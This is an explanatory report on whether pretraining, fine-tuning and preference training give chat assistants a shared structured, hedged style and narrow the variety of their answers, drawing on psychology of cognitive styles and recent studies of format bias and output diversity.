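# Does training select for a characteristic cognitive style in language models?

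## What a cognitive style is and how language models are trained

Language models are computer programs that write text. Most people know them as chat assistants, such as ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. The companies build these assistants separately, but their answers often look alike. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the assistants share a way of thinking or only a way of formatting text. The question has some practical importance because people with very different values and habits of mind now consult the same few assistants.

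When someone asks whether to repair a nine-year-old washing machine or buy a new one, a typical chat answer opens with "it depends". It then covers age, repair cost and energy use under bold labels, with two or three bullet points each. It ends with a rule of thumb (a machine should be replaced if the repair costs more than half the price of a new one), a caveat about the warranty, and an offer to compare models. A neighbour would more likely say that her own machine died at ten years old and that the last repair was a waste of money.

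The chat answer breaks the question into parts, lists them, and qualifies its conclusion. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on formatting habits, describes the same default, with bullet points for casual questions and headings that nobody requested. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text and found that 12 of them overproduced numbered lists, while hedging language averaged 83% above the human level. This report calls this structured, dense, even-toned manner the assistant style, though it may not be one style at all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scores lists, headers, stock openings and stock closings separately, which seems wise because a model could drop the closing offer and still use just as many bullet points.

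### Cognitive style in psychology

In psychology, a person's "cognitive style" is how they habitually process information, as distinct from how well they do it. *Cognitive/Learning Styles*, a reference page on instructional design, associates ability with peak performance and style with typical performance. An ability ranges from zero to some maximum, and more of it is usually better, whereas a style usually lies between two poles, and being near one means only a tendency to behave in a certain way. The share of algebra problems a language model solves is a measure of ability. Whether it starts by listing cases or by recalling a similar problem, when either would work, is closer to a style.

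According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers were studying cognitive styles as early as the 1950s, but mainstream psychology lost interest in the late 1970s. Work continued in education and business, often without a clear account of what a style was. Kozhevnikov, Evans and Kosslyn (2014) tried to give one in *Cognitive style as environmentally sensitive individual differences in cognition*. They define a style as a pattern of adaptation to the outside world that grows from innate predispositions and is then shaped by changing demands. On that definition, a style is more like a learned habit than a fixed trait.

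Two contrasts from this literature come up repeatedly in work on language models. The better known is between analytic and holistic thinking, which *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) used to describe differences between Western and East Asian thought. Analytic thinkers detach an object from its context, categorize it by its attributes, and use rules about the category to explain its behavior. They lean on formal logic and avoid contradiction. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole field and explain events by the relationships within it. They trust experience over abstract logic, expect change, tolerate contradiction, and look for a "Middle Way" between opposed claims. In the paper's historical example, Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, "gravity", whereas Chinese thinkers looked to a field of forces around it.

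A common test of the difference uses sets of three pictures. A person shown a rabbit, a dog and a carrot might pair the rabbit with the dog because both are mammals, or with the carrot because rabbits eat carrots. The second kind of pairing is called relational. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* reports on Chinese farmers who completed 14 such sets, and it measures holistic thought by the percentage of relational pairings. Differences in holistic thought don't follow a simple East-West divide. Earlier work found it more common in China's rice-farming areas than in its wheat-farming ones. Across the five studies in *Beyond East and West*, Brazilians were always more holistic than Americans and sometimes more holistic than Chinese participants.

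The washing-machine answer is analytic in that it divides the question into age, cost and energy use. But the "it depends" and the reluctance to choose a side look more like the search for a middle way, which Nisbett and colleagues count as holistic. The assistant style, if there is one, is therefore not clearly analytic or holistic.

The other contrast, between rational and experiential thinking, comes from the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who proposed that everyone has two systems for processing information. Phillips (2017), in *Rational-Experiential Inventory*, describes the rational system as conscious, relatively slow, analytical and mainly verbal, and the experiential system as fast, automatic and more closely tied to emotion. Epstein et al. (1996), in *Individual-Differences in Intuitive-Experiential and Analytical-Rational Thinking Styles*, built a questionnaire to measure how far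 people rely on each. They treated the two modes as independent rather than as opposite ends of one scale, so a person can score high on both or low on both. Pacini and Epstein (1999), in *The relation of rational and experiential information processing styles*, later split the scales into ability (how good people think they are at a mode) and engagement, which slightly blurs the line between style and ability. The questionnaire also relies on self-report, and although researchers can give the same items to a language model, it is far from clear what its answers would measure.

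If a cognitive style is an adaptation to circumstances, it should change when they do. A more awkward problem is that tests of the same style often disagree. Na, Grossman and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, gave people ten measures of analytic versus holistic thinking. The construct distinguished between groups, but within groups the correlations among the measures were negligible, so someone who pairs the rabbit with the carrot is hardly more likely than the next person to look holistic on another test. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* reports a similar pattern in children. Fewer than a tenth of the correlations between tasks exceeded 0.30, and none reached significance in all three cultures.

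A single test score does not establish a cognitive style in a person or a language model. Likewise, a model's frequent use of bullet points is weak evidence that it will group rabbits with dogs.

### How developers train a model

Olmo 3 is a convenient example to follow because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large collection of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. For Olmo 3, this collection was up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining trains the model to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, by lowering the average of −log p(next token | text so far). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 of the 56 days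 spent on the larger reasoning model.

The product is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It might answer the washing-machine question, but it may well continue with three more questions instead, as if the text were a page from a household forum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same prediction task on different text. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, and training rewards the model for giving high probability to the text of those answers, including any headings and bullets. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting what data a model trained on, includes "well-formatted responses" in its definition of what SFT teaches.

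In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train the assistant to give answers more like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to the judgements and then train the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

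Reasoning training teaches a model to write out steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule replaces the reward model, and training rewards final answers that the rule accepts, such as the right number. In its pure form, this method doesn't grade the steps, so the way the model writes them either led to accepted answers or was already there before this training. Developers also train models to imitate reasoning traces that another model wrote, which rewards copying both the content of the traces and the way they are written.

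Actual pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, explains that both main variants go through SFT on reasoning traces before they split. The Think variant then gets its own preference training and reinforcement learning, while the Instruct variant gets ordinary example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. So the Instruct variant has been trained on reasoning traces even though it answers without visible reasoning.

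Between pretraining and post-training, Olmo 3 goes through 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. The resulting base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so finding the assistant style in it does not show that the style came from ordinary human writing.

### Three claims, and two kinds of change

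The claim that training gives language models a cognitive style requires separate evidence that models share a pattern, that training causes it, and that it is a pattern of thinking as well as wording. Models could share a pattern for other reasons, such as companies attaching similar standing instructions to every conversation. "Training" is also ambiguous, since pretraining is training too, and much of the dispute is about which stage produces the pattern.

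The claim about thinking is the hardest to establish. *The Last Fingerprint* argues that heavy em-dash use and formulaic transitions come from the same structural habit as headings and bullets, and that they remain when a user forbids formatting. The habit would then extend beyond layout, but it would still be a habit of writing. *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) scores the reasoning traces themselves for habits such as "thinking about thinking". Models from one family had very similar profiles, and so did some models from different families. But a trace is also text, and a model may write "let me check that" without checking anything.

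It is also easy to confuse a shift in a model's average answer with a narrowing of the variety among its answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model the washing-machine question five times and counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 bullet points, an average of 2. If the counts after further training are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average has shifted toward lists, but the answers vary as much as before. Narrowing would occur if the counts became 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, with the same average but no variety. Training can also do both, for example by producing five answers with 7 bullets each.

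Narrowing within each model does not make models alike, either. One company's assistant could settle on 2 bullets every time and another's on 9.

### Where the explanations part

One view is that the style comes from post-training. People who compare answers tend to favour the organised one, and preference training then makes such answers more probable, by a factor that grows with their score. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 head-to-head comparisons on Compar:IA, a French site where users vote between two models' answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which model wrote it and for other formatting. The study found associations in votes and did not train any models, but its results suggest that preference training would shift models toward using more bold text.

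The pretraining view, which Fortier, Chen and West (2026) defend in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, is that models acquire the sameness in pretraining and that later stages reveal or magnify it. Across four models, answers to open-ended prompts were already strikingly similar in meaning after SFT, before any preference training, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. They measured how much a model's answers to one prompt resemble each other, so their results are evidence about narrowing. In their sample answers, the ideas had converged by the end of SFT, while bold type and other formatting increased later. The two views may partly explain different things. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, blame both skewed training data and a training process that amplifies whatever is frequent in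 it.

Others doubt that there is a single style to explain. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier, a program trained to identify which model wrote an answer. Even among four sizes of Qwen-2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models evidently have habits of their own, but this doesn't settle the matter, since they can differ recognisably and still share a broader style.

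The main question dividing the post-training and pretraining views is what a base model does once a prompt gets it to behave like an assistant, and how much preference training adds after that. The doubters ask instead whether models that went through the same stages at different companies end up with the same style or each with a narrow style of its own.

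## The view that post-training selects for one style

On this view, a uniform style can appear even if nobody wants one. A base model can answer a question about a washing machine with a list, a paragraph or a neighbour's anecdote. Strong enough preference training can make a form that raters only slightly favour appear in almost every answer.

Post-training clearly changes how models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings of news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, stories and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, removed base-model text that had degenerated into nonsense, and ran the rest through AI-writing detectors. Pangram, the most accurate detector,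 flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since machines wrote both sets, the detectors were evidently responding to something that post-training adds. These results don't show whether that was lists, vocabulary or sentence rhythm. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so the difference could come from imitating example answers as well as from preference training.

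### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In RLHF, developers train a model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities come apart. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the quantity to maximise as

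average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the base model

and the model that maximises it follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one divides each product by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty here, but many papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of this β. DPO aims at the same optimum.

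Suppose a model starts with lists in 30% of its answers and prose in 70%, and every list receives one more unit of reward than every prose answer. At β = 1, the weight for lists is 0.30 × 2.72, or about 0.82, while the weight for prose stays at 0.70, so the share of lists becomes 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%. At β = 3 the share is 90%, and at β = 5 it is 98.5%.

One unit of reward is a fairly large gap, though. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often raters pick one answer over the other. A gap of one unit means they pick the list 73% of the time. The table shows the results for weaker preferences, again starting from 30% lists.

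| How often raters pick the list | Reward gap | Lists at β = 1 | Lists at β = 3 | Lists at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 32% | 35% | 39% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 44% | 73% | 90% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 54% | 90% | 98.5% |

A 65% preference is enough to put lists in nine answers out of ten at β = 5. A 52% preference has very little effect until β is much larger, but at β = 50 it puts lists in 96% of answers. Values that high are plausible. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study of format bias, used penalty weights of 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Those weights correspond to β values of 10 and 100, respectively.

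However, the formula describes a model that can represent any distribution over answers and has been trained all the way to the optimum, which real training may never reach. The worked example also gives every list the same bonus on every prompt. If a reward model gave lists a bonus for recipes and a penalty for letters of condolence, the same formula would produce a model that varies its format to suit the prompt.

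Reward training also can only shift probability among the kinds of answer that the starting model already gives, since a base probability of zero stays at zero after any multiplication. That starting model has usually been through SFT, so the 30% in the example might come from imitation.

### What reward models score highly

The argument needs evidence that reward models favour particular forms. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers that contained a list, bold type, an emoji or some other pattern, and made a second version of each with only the pattern removed. They had seven preference models (reward models and other models that judge answers) compare 200 such pairs for each pattern. A model with no bias should pick the formatted version about half the time.

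Most of the models strongly preferred bold type. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5% of the time, and five of the six other models picked it between 77.5% and 99.25% of the time. The results for lists were more mixed. Two models favoured the list in roughly nine pairs out of ten, but two others picked it 50% and 50.5% of the time. ArmoRM, the model at 50.5%, scores several qualities of an answer separately, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues think this makes its scores depend less on formatting, though it still picked the bold version 98% of the time. So the pressure towards lists depends a good deal on which reward model a developer uses.

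Longer answers also tend to win. In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 was the judge, on a different set of comparisons, the averages were 325 and 239. These figures are weaker evidence of a bias, because longer answers often contain more information.

The same researchers also examined how a reward model learns to prefer lists. They removed every pair that contained a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model picked the list 77.5% of the time. At 0.14%, it still picked the list 71.5% of the time. A few raters who strongly prefer lists could probably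 supply that many pairs.

Next they trained assistants with reward models of this kind. A post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters already used plenty of bold type and lists, and DPO increased both with all four reward models they tried. One of the four had been trained on data without either pattern, but they had built it on the same post-trained Llama model, so perhaps it inherited the preference from there. The effect was stronger with methods in which the assistant keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. After 20,000 prompts, one such method had produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. Their explanation is that a model can add a list far more easily than it can improve its content.

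These experiments show that the mechanism works when researchers plant a bias in a small model, but not how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's style came about this way. They also suggest that developers could avoid the effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model with separate scores for quality and format, then used only the quality score. This correction reduced how often the reward model picked bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53%, while its accuracy on a standard benchmark of preference judgements stayed about the same.

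### Do lists win because they help?

Raters may prefer lists because they make some answers easier to follow. Repair instructions, for example, are usually easier to follow as numbered steps than as a paragraph. If that is the reason, selecting for lists would be no more suspicious than selecting for correct spelling.

Ordinary votes can't settle this, because the answer with the list may also give better advice. Adjusting for other features, as *What Wins a Vote?* did for bold text, helps only with the features that someone has measured. Comparisons that hold the content fixed, such as the test in *From Lists to Emojis*, are more informative.

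In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models favour lists over prose. They had a language model rewrite answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions as lists, then rewrite those lists as prose, so that rewriting gave neither version an advantage. The preference models favoured the lists 89.5% of the time.

Human raters, three per pair, favored structure about as much as the reward models did. The models' rankings differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features in the study. For vague answers and for jargon-heavy answers, they differed more than half the time. Reward models therefore seem to have exaggerated people's preference for vagueness and jargon, but roughly matched their preference for lists.

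The evidence doesn't clearly show that reward models amplify the human preference for lists. In a sample of their training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure, well below the reward models' 89.5%, but those pairs also differed in content. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the formatting, the human preference for it was stronger.

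The objection is therefore partly right, because people do like lists even when the list adds no information. Holding content fixed cannot show whether this preference is justified, since a list can still have the real benefit of being easier to scan. There is some reason to doubt that the preference is always justified. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 chose worse content in bold type over better content without it. A paid rater who has to compare two answers quickly may also value scanning more than someone who asks for advice after a bereavement. The questions from Chatbot Arena were all single sentences, so they provide little evidence about cases like that.

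The selection argument hardly depends on whether the preference is justified. If 65% of people would choose a list and 35% would choose prose, a model trained to the optimum at β = 5 produces lists 90% of the time, including for people who would have chosen prose. A better test of whether selection has gone wrong is whether the reward varies with the question, so that it is higher for lists than for prose when the user wants repair steps and lower when the user wants condolences.

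This kind of selection would make different companies' models alike only if the companies used similar rewards. That is plausible at least for open models, since all four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* learned from the same collection of preference data, which many other open reward models also use.

### Familiar text and favourite words

Raters may also have preferences they are unaware of. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people have a "typicality bias" towards text that feels familiar and is easy to process. The paper uses the probability that a base model gives to a text as a proxy for its familiarity.

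To look for the bias, they turned to HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and they examined whether the more probable answer also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their model of the reward is

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability)

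where α is zero if raters have no taste for familiar text. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

If we put this reward into the formula above, equally useful answers get new probabilities proportional to their base probabilities raised to the power 1 + αβ. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the power is 2, training changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. If the power is 4, the most likely joke gets 94% and the least likely gets less than 0.1%.

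Typicality bias therefore narrows a model's answers around whatever the base model already favoured. By itself, it explains why an assistant keeps telling the same joke better than it explains why assistants use bullet points. If a base model usually answers in prose, a preference for familiar text should favour prose. Typicality bias also makes it harder to attribute the style to either pretraining or post-training, because post-training narrows the answers towards those that pretraining made most likely.

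The estimate of α deserves some caution. The paired answers have equal ratings for correctness, but a clearer answer could be both more probable and more helpful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also fitted α to the average log-probability per token, so their estimates can't be used directly in a formula for whole answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, so collecting more ratings would not remove it. But the same paper reports that narrowing is not guaranteed, because with some models and datasets the answers were more varied than the text that training aimed to match.

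Raters' tastes may also shape vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They gave the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and counted the words in the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The exact ratios mean little, because each model produced only a little over two million words, and 0.6 per million is therefore one or two occurrences. "Radar" also rose sharply, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar. Still, of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by AI, 28 were more common in the post-trained model's text.

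Post-training includes SFT and safety training as well as preference training, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment that imitated the work of raters. They generated many versions of 50 abstracts from keywords and formed 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They left out 21 of the most notorious words because "delve" had already provoked a backlash. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after they removed careless participants, people chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

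That preference is real but tiny. It belongs in the top row of the table above, where only very strong optimisation would turn it into a habit. One detail also fits the hypothesis poorly. In pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out. The comparison was unplanned and a few pairs can't show much, but the case that raters caused the vocabulary is weaker than the case that they reward bold type.

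The evidence is even weaker for rhetorical habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the emphatic correction ("not a tool, but a partner") that models overuse, and names RLHF as "probably the decisive" source. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference. It compares human writing with text from post-trained models but not base models, so it can't show whether the habit came from preference training or pretraining.

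Some habits arise without raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. People who assemble example answers also select a style, even if they only meant to collect stories.

### Style guidance that developers write

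Developers also make deliberate choices about style. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The version from early 2025 had a section called "Be approachable", which described a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner and how to adapt it. Another section, "Use appropriate style", gave default guidance on formatting and delivery. OpenAI's summary mentioned "neat bullet points" and "concise code snippets", with the goal of clarity and usability. Such a document can influence training through the instructions raters receive or the choice of example answers.

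Some of the assistant style may thus exist because a company asked for it, but one company's document can hardly explain the whole pattern. In 2024, before that version came out, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found a strong tendency towards bold type and lists in the top-ranking models on a public leaderboard, including models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, organising its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision also "retires much of the detailed style guidance", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the style rules have gone.

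The retired material went beyond formatting. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections. He thinks it was a mistake to treat these as style guidance, because loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. An instruction to be curious is also much closer to a cognitive style than a rule about bullet points is, because it could affect which questions a model asks and which possibilities it considers, as well as how its sentences sound.

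The revision may eventually provide a rough test of whether written guidance had much to do with the lists. If it did, OpenAI's later models should use fewer of them. If they use just as many, raters' preferences and example answers become the more likely sources. The test would be rough because the company will probably change its training data and methods at the same time.

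## The view that the style comes from pretraining

Post-training may only bring out a similarity between assistants that was already there. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor about time from each of four models at each of three stages of post-training. All twelve compare time to a river, including the four from models that had not yet had any preference training.

Fortier and colleagues trace models' preference for rivers to pretraining. They call this kind of convergence "latent" because the base model already favours certain ideas before post-training brings them out. If they are right, changing post-training alone may not make answers more varied. Their claim is mainly about ideas, since a model that keeps choosing rivers could still write about them in prose or bullet points.

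### Answers are already alike after fine-tuning

The first evidence comes from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Fortier and colleagues gave each model 100 open-ended prompts and sampled 50 answers per prompt after every stage of post-training. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, producing similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt.

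| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, which fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. DPO removed about a third of the remaining variety (measured as the distance left to 1) in both Tülu models, compared with 13% to 15% in the Olmo models. Still, the later stages hardly changed which prompts got uniform answers. The rank correlation between consecutive stages was 0.87 to 0.99, so preference training seems to have strengthened a pattern that was already present after SFT.

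Fortier and colleagues left the base models out of the table because a base model needs special prompting to answer coherently, and the difference in prompts would confound the comparison. That is a fair reason, but the missing scores are the most important ones for the argument. The table is compatible with the base version of the smaller Olmo model scoring 0.75 on these prompts, which would mean that SFT added very little, or 0.45, which would mean that SFT caused most of the narrowing.

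It also matters where the SFT data came from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the example answers for Olmo 3, many of which were written by other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, that had already been through post-training. A model that imitates these answers can pick up the effects of the other models' preference training before it has had any itself, so high similarity after SFT does not show that preferences played no part.

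### Rivers and sandwiches

Fortier and colleagues therefore changed the SFT data themselves. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is the thing the topic is compared to. None of the 30 used the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles they expected the model to choose for those topics. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each of the five topics.

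Training the model on the format was enough to bring out favourite metaphors. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average, the favourite accounted for 39% of the metaphors on its topic, although the answers for hope were more spread out. A less common sentence pattern, "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", produced similar favourites, but they were somewhat less dominant. Since the training examples contained none of these pairings, they must have come from pretraining.

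Next they tried to plant a metaphor. They trained a new model with one added example per test topic, using the same request as in the test. When the planted vehicle was already the most common one, its share rose to 48–92%, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1–12%. They also planted food metaphors, with time as a sandwich, nostalgia as a cupcake and doubt as a piece of sushi, but the model never used them. After training on the sandwich, it still called time a river in 48% of cases.

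This failure is surprising because the selected model had seen the sandwich 14 times, once in each pass through the training data. Updating all of the model's parameters, instead of the small add-on trained in the main experiments, didn't help either. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

Their own follow-up weakens that conclusion. When they put five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor into the data, the model did learn it. Seven copies are less than 1% of about a thousand examples, and real post-training data can repeat a pattern far more often. Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse stories, for instance, appeared 3,053 times in one model's data. The experiment shows that a rare example is unlikely to displace a pattern the model already produces often. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test large shifts in the data,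 so their experiment doesn't show that millions of examples with a shared slant would also have little effect.

### Making a base model converge

If convergence is latent, it should be possible to bring it out without further training. Fortier and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Given a plain prompt ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), Llama compared time to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. They agreed less on nostalgia, which they most often compared to a time machine, a blanket or a ghost.

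This is probably the best evidence for the pretraining view, since the model had no post-training. But Olmo 3's midtraining included assistant-like text, so its response to the friendly opening could partly be imitation of older chat models. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge.

Imitation of assistants probably doesn't fully explain the convergence, which also appeared when the prompt contained three ordinary metaphors and no assistant. With well-known examples in the prompt, 82% of Llama's metaphors for time compared it to a river. With less conventional examples, 27% did, and most of the rest were spread across 26 other comparisons. The base model can evidently answer either conventionally or with more variety, and the prompt influences which it does.

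Post-training might make a similar selection. The most common metaphors in Llama's base model sometimes changed after fine-tuning, from a bridge to a map for language and from a time machine to a photograph for nostalgia. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several converging patterns, and that different prompts or training data expose different ones. This is more believable than the idea that pretraining settles the answer, but it also means that much still depends on post-training.

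Fortier and colleagues also did not examine the pretraining text in any depth, and in a preliminary check, frequency in that text could not by itself predict which metaphors would converge. They also did not ask people for metaphors for comparison. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are clichés, and a hundred human writers might produce quite a few of each.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, reach a similar view by comparing base and post-trained models token by token. They estimate a "branching factor":

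branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, it could reduce the branching factor by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2.

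Post-training narrows the output a great deal, at least under ordinary prompts. To find out how, Yang and colleagues let a large base model write answers and had a small post-trained model supply a single word wherever the base model was uncertain. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. They infer that alignment uses stylistic words such as "Sure" to steer a model toward continuations with little branching that the base model could already produce. But the small model supplied words exactly where the large one was most uncertain, so it may have removed some of the branching directly.

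### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the training data determine where variety disappears. They followed 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model, including the base model, across 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested questions. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt.

The main measure is the average distance in meaning between answers, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing. A second measure, the Vendi score, converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated). Two further measures cover the variety of words and phrases, and how far the answers contradict or imply one another.

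On average, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the fully trained models. Wording did not narrow in the same way. In story writing, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was writing more or less the same story in many different words.

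The 13 versions belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model:

- **Think** imitates about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models at the SFT stage.
- **Instruct** starts from Think's SFT version and imitates about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** skips imitation and DPO. Its six versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

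The next table gives the change in diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct started from Think's SFT version, so its diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level before its own fine-tuning raised it to 62%. Nearly all of the lost diversity returned on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but on two of the 15 tasks the second round of fine-tuning reduced diversity further.

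Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery largely to the broader data. This is plausible, and it counts against the view that pretraining fixes how narrow a model becomes. But the Instruct data also lack the reasoning traces found in the Think data, and the model trained on them had a different starting point. The study compares existing models rather than changing one factor at a time, so Karouzos and colleagues say only that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with data composition.

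The final levels of variety also give the pretraining view some support. Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages but finished at similar levels, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not the final level. The shared base model could explain why the two lines finished so close together, but so could the similar DPO and reinforcement learning that both went through, and two lines are too few to tell.

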